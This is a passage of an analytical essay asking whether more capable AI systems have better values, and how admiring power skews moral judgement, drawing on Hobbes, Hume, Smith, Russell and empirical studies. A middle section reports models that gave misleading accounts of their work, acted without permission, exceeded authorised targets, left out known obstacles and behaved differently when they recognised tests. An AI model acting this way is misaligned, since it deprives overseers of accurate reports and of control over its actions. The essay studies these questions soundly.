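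Defenders of the premise can answer that the swindler doesn't really understand that robbery is wrong, and only knows that other people call it wrong. This answer preserves the claim that moral understanding motivates people to act well, but weakens the claim that intelligence leads to moral understanding. If a clever man can know every argument and still not understand, his intelligence was not enough for moral understanding, and a machine's might not be either.

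Bostrom argues that even if Hume is wrong and moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming such beliefs. The argument from moral truths therefore needs a very strong version of its last premise, in which moral motivation usually outweighs other desires.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have questioned whether Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence suits the argument about the dangers of AI. They say the machines predicted in that argument would have general intelligence, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about skill in reaching goals. A generally intelligent machine might also be able to question its goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument holds despite their criticism.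 A machine that can question its goals might well keep them, since it would have to judge them by some standard, and the only standards it has may come from those same goals.

None of the three arguments gives a strong reason to expect an agent to have good values just because it is skilled at reaching its goals. They are more persuasive if the agent already cares about acting well, because intelligence would help it work out what acting well involves.

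### Larger models and human verdicts

Researchers can also compare existing AI systems. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), bin Ahmad and Takemoto gave 52 language models thousands of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. They compared the models' choices with those of people in the Moral Machine experiment, which collected 40 million decisions from around the world.

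The dilemmas varied nine features, such as whether the potential victims were human, young or crossing legally. For each feature, the researchers calculated how much it changed the probability that the model or the human participants would spare someone. They then measured the distance between the two:

distance = √(sum of the nine squared differences)

The median distance for commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude was 0.9, the same as for a model that differed from people by 0.3 on each of the nine features (√(9 × 0.09) = 0.9).

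Among models whose number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) is public, larger ones tended to make choices closer to people's, with a correlation of −0.54 between size and distance from human choices. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), Takemoto extended the comparison to 75 model versions and found a correlation of −0.73. He estimated that distance is proportional to size raised to the power −0.10. By this estimate, the distance is about 21% smaller for a model ten times as large, and halving it takes a model about a thousand times as large.

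Models that reason at length before answering were also closer. Takemoto's estimates imply that such reasoning reduced the distance by about 30% for a model with one billion parameters, but only 9% for one with 100 billion.

More capable models did not always match people more closely, however. In the earlier study, versions of GPT-4 were 0.6 to 0.8 from people, while most of the newer and generally more capable GPT-4o and o1 models were 0.9 to 1.0 away. Claude 3 Opus, the most capable model in its family, was further from people (1.2) than Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest (0.9 to 1.0).

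A close match with human choices also doesn't show that a model has good values. The human participants somewhat preferred to save people who were physically fit or of high status. A model that ignored both features but matched people on the other seven would have a distance of about 0.36, although many would consider it fairer than a model that matched people perfectly. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto note that the German ethics code for automated driving calls for equal treatment regardless of such characteristics.

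The dilemmas test whether a model gives the answer that people tend to give, so they measure something closer to moral competence than to moral motivation. Larger models are better at learning patterns in what people write, so they could do well on the dilemmas without caring about the people in the road.

### How much training explains

Myers and Everett argue that the correlation mostly reflects companies' efforts to make their models behave well. In one common method, people compare a model's answers, and the company trains the model to give more answers like the ones those people prefer. Companies also have testers try to provoke harmful answers, then correct the weaknesses the testers find. Myers and Everett argue that an equally capable model without such training would be less aligned with human morality.

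Takemoto's results can't show whether they are right. He mostly tested models that companies had already trained to follow instructions, because models that have learned only to predict text often give unreliable answers to such questions. He had no comparison group of large models without that training, so he could not tell how much size contributes by itself.

Takemoto checked whether newer models were closer to people than older models of the same size, as one might expect if training methods had improved. They were not, but 95% of the models dated from 2024 or 2025, which left little time for a trend to appear. He also acknowledges that larger models tend to have bigger budgets and more sophisticated designs.

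The effect of training may depend on a model's size. A small model might learn to refuse requests that contain certain words, while a larger one might learn what makes a request harmful. Researchers could test this by giving models of several sizes the same training and measuring each model's behaviour before and after. If larger models behaved no better than small ones beforehand but improved more, capability would be making the training more effective but not producing good values on its own.

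### A more capable model that OpenAI withheld

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, says the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessor with users about what it had and had not done. She also said it was worse about going ahead with tasks without permission and using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision.

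Results from the previous model had seemed to support the opposite conclusion. OpenAI's announcement earlier in September, *GPT-6 Astra*, called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". In a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible, GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for public use, did so in 48%. Two successive gains in capability at OpenAI thus came with opposite changes in behaviour.

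Jain's explanation suggests that the persistence that makes a system more competent can also make it less respectful of what its users want. She described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing it from being "lazy" when it meets an obstacle. OpenAI had made GPT-6.1 Astra less lazy. A model that doesn't give up easily will complete more tasks, but it may treat a missing permission as another obstacle to get around.

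GPT-6.1 Astra is only one model, and the news reports give no figures for how much worse it was. Its misleading reports might also have been errors rather than attempts to deceive. Still, the tests concerned honesty and restraint while the model carried out a task, so they are better evidence of how it would treat its users than a verdict on an imaginary car crash.

OpenAI also did not release the model to the public. If companies withhold capable models that behave badly, the capable models people use will behave better than capable models in general. Users may attribute this good behaviour to intelligence when it is partly due to screening.

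That screening may become harder. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when describing its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave with users.

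### When the inference is reasonable

An invented example shows how much depends on training. Suppose that developers carefully train 90% of capable systems to have good values. Of the trained systems, 90% behave well, compared with 20% of the untrained ones. The probability that a capable system behaves well is then:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83

If developers train only half of capable systems, the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, although the systems are just as capable as before.

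Suppose companies also test their systems before release. The tests pass every system that behaves well and fail three-quarters of those that don't. The table shows how likely a capable system is to behave well, with and without these tests.

| Share of capable systems with careful training | All capable systems | Capable systems that pass the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.83 |
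| 10% | 0.27 | 0.60 |

Capability is evidence of good behaviour only if capable systems are more likely to behave well than less capable ones, so a high probability among capable systems is not enough. If developers trained 90% of both groups with the same success, systems in both would behave well with probability 0.83, and we would learn nothing about a system's behaviour from its capability. If developers instead trained only half of the less capable systems, the probability for that group would fall to 0.55, and capability would be evidence of good behaviour.

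It can be reasonable to expect a more capable system to behave better when the leading companies put more effort than others into training and testing. Someone who knows nothing else about two chatbots might sensibly guess that the better-known company's stronger model also behaves better. Myers and Everett accept that such judgements may be roughly correct at present, but say that intelligence is the wrong reason for making them.

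The guess becomes unreliable when capability no longer indicates safety training. Competition might lead a company to spend less on safety, or a developer might release a powerful model without safety training. In the example, such a model has only a 20% chance of behaving well, but someone who judges it by its capability will still put the chance at 83%.

The correlation also gives less support to what Myers and Everett's participants inferred when a breakthrough made OmegaAI more intelligent. Different systems can differ in how their makers trained them, but OmegaAI was the same system before and after the breakthrough, and participants read nothing about new training in values. In the example, becoming more capable without further training would leave a trained system's chance of behaving well at 90% and an untrained system's at 20%. Participants had reason to raise their estimate only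 if they thought that the breakthrough also improved OmegaAI's training, or that intelligence would help it act on good values it already had.

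## How admiration of power can affect moral judgement

People may also think well of a powerful agent just because they admire it, without reasoning about its values. Philosophers worried about this long before computers, when they wrote about gods, generals and rich men. Their main concern was power rather than competence, which is only one source of power. Their arguments may still apply to AI, since a more capable system can usually do more.

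### Honour without approval

In *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defines a man's power as his present means of getting some future good. Some of these means are abilities, such as strength, prudence and eloquence. Others, such as riches, reputation and friends, come from those abilities or from luck, and help him acquire more. Hobbes says a man's worth is what others would give for the use of his power, so an able general is worth more in wartime than in peacetime.

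For Hobbes, to honour someone is to show that one values him highly, by obeying, trusting, agreeing with, imitating or fearing him. Such honour "consisteth only in the opinion of power", so a great and difficult act brings honour whether it is just or unjust. Hobbes mentions a hymn that praises the god Mercury for inventing music by noon on the day he was born and stealing Apollo's cattle before night. He adds that people once saw no dishonour in piracy, and that duels were still honourable in his time although illegal.

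On Hobbes's account, people can honour an agent without morally approving of it, and he doesn't claim that Mercury's worshippers thought it was just to steal cattle. A researcher should therefore not treat obedience or imitation as a sign of approval. But Hobbes also writes that trusting a man shows a good opinion of his virtue as well as his power, and an observer who sees only the trust can't tell how much of it comes from each.

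Two of Hobbes's remarks apply directly to chatbots. He says that success gives a man a reputation for wisdom or good fortune, which leads others to fear him or rely on him, and that eloquence is power because it looks like prudence. A chatbot that writes fluently might likewise gain a reputation for good judgement. But prudence is an ability, so people who drew this conclusion would be inferring one kind of competence from another, and not yet inferring good values.

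### Sympathy with the powerful

David Hume's section *Of our esteem for the rich and powerful*, in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), considers three explanations for this esteem. People may enjoy thinking about the houses and gardens of the rich. They may hope to benefit from the owner's wealth. Or they may share the owner's satisfaction through sympathy, which for Hume is the process by which feelings pass from one person to another.

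Hume argues that sympathy is the main reason people respect the rich and powerful. Hope of benefit can't be the main reason, he says, because people respect them even when they have nothing to gain. Captors treat prisoners of war according to their rank, and people respect a man for his rich ancestors, who are dead and can't help anyone. Hume also doubts that people respect all rich men out of a habit of expecting help from them. There may not be one rich man in a hundred from whom a person can expect anything, so the habit could never form. People respect even a miser, who will hardly ever spend his money, because they share the pleasure he takes in being able to spend it.

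Hume's argument is weaker for AI. People who use a chatbot do benefit from its abilities, often within seconds, so they could easily form the habit that Hume thought impossible. Sympathy also explains less, because many people doubt that a chatbot enjoys anything, though they could still sympathise with its owner. Hume thinks we admire a convenient house because we imagine how much it pleases its owner, and visitors might admire a huge data centre for the same reason.

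Hume gets closer to moral judgement in a later part of the *Treatise*, *Of greatness of mind*, where he discusses military heroes. He says that people who reflect coolly on conquest think of ruined provinces and sacked cities, and while they do, they are more inclined to hate the hero than admire him. But when they turn their attention to the man himself, they find something "so dazzling in his character" that they can't help admiring him. Their sympathy with his elevated feelings overpowers their pain at the harm he does to society.

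On Hume's account, the same person can judge a conqueror harshly or leniently depending on what she is thinking about. Hume says that when we sympathize with a proud man's satisfaction, we blame him less for his dangerous conduct. Someone can therefore blame the conqueror less while still remembering the cities he sacked, and without coming to believe that he meant well.

Hume also limits his praise of heroes. Corsa (2015) quotes him as saying that the virtues of greatness, without benevolence to regulate them, "are fit only to make a tyrant or a public robber". People dazzled by a hero may admire qualities that would make a bad man more dangerous.

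### Mistaking one kind of respect for another

Adam Smith made the strongest claim about how admiring power affects moral judgement. In *Of the Corruption of Our Moral Sentiments*, a chapter of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, he calls the disposition to admire the rich and powerful, and to despise or neglect the poor, the "most universal cause" of that corruption. Smith also considers this disposition necessary to maintain the order of society. Liu, in *Smith at 300*, calls the passage puzzling and says it raises more questions than it answers.

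Smith thinks that respect for greatness and respect for virtue are different feelings, and that anyone who pays attention can tell them apart. But they are similar enough that inattentive people mistake one for the other. Someone feels respect for a powerful man, takes it for the respect that virtue deserves, and so comes to think him virtuous. This is the closest any of these philosophers comes to describing merging.

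Smith also says that people excuse the powerful, and that they resent a poor man's single lapse more than a rich man's constant and open contempt for the same rules. This could be merging, if they believe the rich man has a better character. But they could also think the rules apply less strictly to him, or be afraid to criticise him.

People also imitate the powerful, including their vices. Smith describes vain men who present themselves as fashionably immoral, although they privately disapprove of the behaviour and may not be guilty of it. Their moral beliefs have not changed, so admiration has corrupted their conduct more than their judgement.

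Like Hume, Smith doubts that self-interest explains much of this admiration. He writes in *The Essays of Adam Smith* that people defer to their superiors more often because they admire the advantages of high position than because they expect favours. If so, people might keep admiring a powerful AI company even if they gained nothing from its products.

Smith thought that success could sometimes be evidence of good character. He argues that people in ordinary professions usually need both ability and honesty to succeed, because they depend on their neighbours' good opinion and are not powerful enough to escape the law. At court, success depends on the favour of vain and ignorant superiors, so a flatterer may do better than an honest man. A tradesman's success is therefore better evidence of honesty than a courtier's.

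The same test applies to AI companies. If customers can check how a system behaves, and courts punish the company for deceiving customers, the system's commercial success is some evidence that it behaves well. Its success is much weaker evidence if customers mostly reward systems for flattering them.

### Worship and prediction

Russell (1903), in *A Free Man's Worship*, describes another way people could come to believe that a powerful being is good. He thinks early worshippers bowed to their gods' power without asking whether the gods deserved it. In the Book of Job, God answers Job's complaints from a whirlwind, and Russell thinks the answer displays God's power and knowledge but gives no hint of his goodness. As people's moral ideas developed, some found it repugnant to worship power alone. They kept worshipping but came to believe that the powerful being was secretly good as well.

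Smith describes inattentive observers who mistake what they feel, while Russell describes worshippers who are trying to justify what they already do. These explanations lead to different predictions about AI. If Smith is right, people should make the error less often when they pay closer attention to why they respect a system. If Russell is right, the belief that a system's values are good should be strongest among people who already rely on it and would be uncomfortable to find that it didn't deserve their reliance.

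Russell gives an account of how religion developed but no evidence for it. A religious reader could also answer that she believes in God's goodness for reasons unrelated to his power, such as scripture or her own experience, and so is not merging the two.

In *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946), George Orwell uses the term "power worship" for an error of prediction as much as of morality. In 1940, when Germany was winning the war, Burnham, an American political writer, took a German victory more or less for granted. In the winter of 1944–45, when Russian armies were advancing quickly, he wrote that Russia was close to conquering all of Europe and Asia. Orwell points out that each time, Burnham predicted that whatever was happening would continue. He thinks people who worship power are prone to this mistake because whoever is winning seems invincible to them.

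In Orwell's view, Burnham's moral error was to see nothing wrong with Nazi methods as long as the Nazis were winning. Burnham had written that a rising social order must break through old moral codes, and that if its leaders win, they "take care in due time of manners and morals". Orwell objects that this would let whoever holds power decide what is right. He also thinks this error led to Burnham's mistaken prediction, because Burnham failed to see that the regime's crimes and follies would bring about its defeat.

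Orwell's evidence is thin. He said what he expected a count of left-wing newspapers' criticisms of Germany to find, without doing the count, and he only imagined a poll about who would win the war. His one real poll, from late 1945, found that 51% of American troops in Germany thought Hitler had done much good before 1939. Germany had already lost by then, so the soldiers were not admiring a winner. A writer who did not admire Germany could also have predicted in 1940 that it would win, just by assuming that the war would continue as it had been going.

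The two errors can occur separately. Someone impressed by recent progress in AI may expect it to continue at the same speed and still have a low opinion of the systems' values. She may be right about the progress, since trends sometimes continue.

### The argument in steps

None of these writers gives the argument in exactly this form, but together they suggest the following:

1. Great power elicits admiration.
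2. Admiration tends to attach to the whole agent, and not just to the quality that prompted it.
3. People who admire a whole agent tend to excuse its faults, imitate it or defer to it.
4. Admiring power can therefore distort moral evaluation.

The conclusion does not mention beliefs about an agent's values. A woman who admires a powerful AI system may know that it lies and still think its lies matter less than other systems' lies. Her moral evaluation has changed, but she would be confusing power with good values only if she also took her admiration as a sign that the system was honest or kind.

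Each premise describes a tendency, so the overall effect could be small even if all three are true. Suppose 60% of people admire a powerful system, half of those extend their admiration to the whole system, and half of those become more lenient towards it. Only 15% of people (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5) would then judge it more leniently because of its power.

### Power without respect

People don't always admire the powerful. A landlord who can evict his tenants has power over them, but they may well despise him. The rich and great people in Smith's examples were respected as well as powerful, so his observations cannot show which of the two made others excuse them.

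*Resources versus Respect* (Fragale, Overbeck and Neale, 2011) separated power from status, meaning respect from others. People expected someone with high power and low status to be dominant and cold, and they judged people with high status more favourably. This suggests that if powerful people seem well-intentioned, it may be because others respect them rather than because they have power.

An AI system could have power without being respected, or the reverse. Software that ranks job applications has considerable power over people who may never have heard of it and have no reason to respect it. A chatbot that wins a mathematics competition may become famous without controlling anything. If people judge machines as they judge other people, the chatbot should benefit more from admiration than the software. But Fragale and colleagues studied how cold people seem to others, which is different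 from how machines seem and from whether someone has bad moral character.

Some of what looks like admiration may be fear. Hobbes counts both love and fear as ways of honouring someone, so his examples of honour do not show that people admired the powerful. Awe may combine admiration and fear. Someone who watches an AI system break into a secure computer network might call it awesome and mean that she is impressed, frightened, or both. People often find capable machines threatening, and fear could make her speak respectfully of the system without improving her opinion of it.

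Power can also change moral judgement without admiration, when people depend on whoever has it. In *More Than Fair*, van der Toorn, Tyler and Jost (2011) found that people who depended more on an authority for their outcomes saw that authority as more legitimate. They explain this as a form of system justification, in which people come to see the arrangements they live under as fair and proper. It is unpleasant to believe that someone controls your income or grades without any right to, so it is easier to believe that they are entitled to their position.

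This finding fits Russell's explanation better than Smith's, because the belief serves a need. It could matter for AI if people came to rely on a system they couldn't easily replace. The owner of a small firm that uses one AI system for accounts, hiring and customer service might come to see the system's authority as legitimate because the firm has no good alternative. But seeing an authority as legitimate means thinking it has a right to decide, and people may think a judge has that right without thinking she is kind. The study therefore supports the claim that power can distort moral judgement, but not the stronger claim that people infer good values from power.

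### Admiring the skill or the agent

A person can admire a violinist's playing and have no opinion of her character. If people generally limit their admiration to the ability itself, admiring an agent's power will not change how they judge its morals.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski bases her moral theory on admiration, so the theory depends on admiration being reliable. In *Moral exemplars in theory and practice* (2013), she proposes to define a good person as "a person like that", while pointing to exemplars such as Confucius or St Francis. In her account, we identify exemplars through admiration and then study them to learn what makes them good, much as people could point to water for thousands of years before chemists learned what it was made of. She defines a virtue as a trait we admire in such a person, and a right act as what such a person would take the balance of reasons to favour.

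If people often admired tyrants for their power, they would choose the wrong exemplars, and Zagzebski's theory would count cruelty as a virtue. She answers that we should trust admiration only when we still feel it after reflection. She accepts that people can be wrong about particular exemplars, but not about most of them. She also says that a person who is admirable in some respect is worth imitating in that respect, so we could imitate a general's courage without his brutality.

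In *Exemplarist Moral Theory*, Linda Zagzebski distinguishes admiration for natural talents, such as a musical ear or a quick mind, from admiration for acquired excellences, such as courage or generosity. Only the second kind identifies moral exemplars. On this view, admiring an AI system for its intelligence gives someone no reason to trust its moral judgement.

This distinction settles what we should conclude from admiration, but the argument about power depends on whether people actually make it. One of Zagzebski's own examples suggests that this may be difficult. She admires Robert Falcon Scott, who led an expedition to the South Pole on which the whole polar party died. She has no wish to go there herself, but says that her admiration makes her want to be the kind of person who could do such a thing. Her admiration has moved from the expedition to a kind of person. That may be right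 in Scott's case, because the expedition took courage, but a conqueror's admirers could move in the same way from admiring his conquests to admiring the kind of person he is.

Stueber (2023), in *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective*, calls admiration "a rather double-edged sword" because we admire people for all kinds of reasons. He asks how admiration could be the basis of morality if we need to understand moral concepts before we can identify exemplars. If he is right, reflection protects people only when they already have moral standards that don't depend on whom they admire. *Rethinking emulation* (2025) argues that admiration is too simple a motive to explain how people acquire the full range of virtues.

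In *When Artists Fall* (2019), Alfred Archer and Benjamin Matheson ask whether it is wrong to honour artists who have made great work but behaved immorally. They argue that honouring someone presents them as someone others ought to admire. This can condone the artist's behaviour by directing attention to the achievement and by treating the artist as an exemplar. It can also give the artist more credibility than they deserve, which makes people less likely to believe the artist's victims.

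People who admire an artist's work may find him more credible without thinking he is a good person. If a film director denies an accusation of assault, for example, people who think his films are profound may give his denial more weight, even if they would never say that great directors are more honest than other people. Similarly, when an AI system's account of an error conflicts with a user's, engineers who have watched the system solve difficult problems may believe it, although this skill is no evidence that it reports its own mistakes honestly.

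Archer and Matheson argue about what honours can do, but they do not measure how often it happens. Their argument still explains how damage could occur even if most people limit their admiration to what earned it. A public award may make a person seem generally admirable to people who know nothing else about them, whatever the judges privately thought of their character.

### Why people might copy everything

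In *The Evolution of Prestige*, the anthropologists Henrich and Gil-White (2001) suggest why admiration might spread from one quality to others. They distinguish prestige from dominance. A dominant person makes others defer through force or threats, while people freely defer to a prestigious person because they want to learn from someone skilled. In return, the skilled person lets learners stay close and watch.

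A learner often can't tell which of a successful person's habits produce the success. Suppose a young man wants to hunt as well as the best hunter in his village. The hunter sharpens his arrows in a particular way, gets up before dawn, avoids certain foods and prays before he sets out. Perhaps only the first two help, but copying all four takes little effort and ensures that he doesn't miss the ones that matter. He may also start to share the hunter's opinions about marriage or politics, which have nothing to do with hunting.

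This is a theory about why people evolved to learn this way, so it does not show that admirers come to think the people they copy are morally good. The young man could copy the hunter's prayers and still think him a cheat. The theory does predict that deference will spread beyond the original skill, as the argument about power requires. But it predicts this only when people defer freely, because someone who defers to a bully has no reason to copy how he prays.

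It is also unclear whether people would learn from a machine in this way. A user who copies a chatbot's manner of arguing may become a better writer, but she can't acquire its abilities by adopting its opinions. But if people evolved to copy skilled people broadly, rather than only their skills, they may adopt a chatbot's opinions even when they could see on reflection that it won't help.

### From admiration to leniency

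The last premise of the argument is that people excuse, imitate or defer to agents they admire. Smith himself limits this premise, saying that a rich man can lose people's respect through vice, although the vice must be very great. Hume thinks that remembering the harm is enough to change our feelings, at least while we remember it.

Power may also lead people to judge an agent more harshly. A judge who takes a bribe seems worse to many people than a shopkeeper who cheats on his taxes, because others depend on her to be fair. Landy and colleagues argue that competence can make an immoral person look worse, which suggests a similar reaction. If this harsher reaction is stronger than admiration, greater power will on average make people less lenient.

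Whether admiration leads to deference is also uncertain. In a study by Landes and colleagues, participants trusted a chatbot more after it had given good advice, but they did not follow its moral advice more.

Researchers could test for leniency by varying an AI system's power and holding everything else constant. Participants might read about a system that schedules operations, either for one small hospital or for every hospital in the country. In both versions, the system is equally accurate and equally well known, and it delays one patient's operation by a week and then hides the mistake. The researchers would ask participants how much they admire the system, how wrong it was to hide the mistake, and how honest they think the system is in general.

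If participants admired the national system more and thought it less wrong for that system to hide the mistake, admiration of power would plausibly explain the milder judgement. If they also thought the system was more honest in general, they might be confusing power with good values. They might instead judge the national system more harshly because they imagine it hiding mistakes from many more patients. To reduce this problem, the researchers could tell participants that both systems were switched off after the incident and had hidden nothing else.

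### Machines and gods

Russell's account of worship might apply to machines if people think of powerful AI systems as they think of gods. *God-like Robots* (Spatola and Urbanska, 2020) reports two experiments that looked for such a resemblance. In the first, participants rated their positive and negative attitudes towards various beings. A cluster analysis grouped AI and robots with divine beings, and placed humans closer to other animals. In the second, participants quickly judged whether strings of letters were real words. They recognised religious words faster than neutral ones after the researchers briefly flashed a hidden word for a god or an artificial agent.

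These results suggest that people connect AI with gods, but not that they think AI is good. People both fear gods and hope for their help, and they could feel similarly about AI because it also seems powerful and strange. Many religions have cruel or indifferent gods, like the ones Hobbes describes, so a person who thinks of AI as godlike might expect it to behave like one of these, such as Mercury.

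In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) report eight pre-registered experiments with 2,462 participants. People were more willing to consider AI recommendations on matters such as entertainment, food, investments and dental treatment when the researchers had led them to think about God.

According to Karataş and Cutright, thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advisers and become more open to AI. They also tested whether people accept AI because it seems mysterious in the way God does, but found no support for this. The effect may therefore come from a lower opinion of humans, rather than from greater admiration for AI or from deference to God spreading to it.

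Karataş and Cutright also examined survey data on 53,563 people in 21 countries and found that their use of automated financial advisers was consistent with the experiments' results. This is only a correlation, and following a program's investment advice is little evidence of what people think of its values.

Researchers could test Russell's idea more directly with a study modelled on Job's story. Participants would read about an AI system that answers a complaint about unfair treatment by listing everything it knows and can do, without addressing the complaint. Half would already depend on the system for something important, such as a medical treatment, and half would not. If Russell is right, the dependent group would be more likely to decide that the system must have had a good reason.
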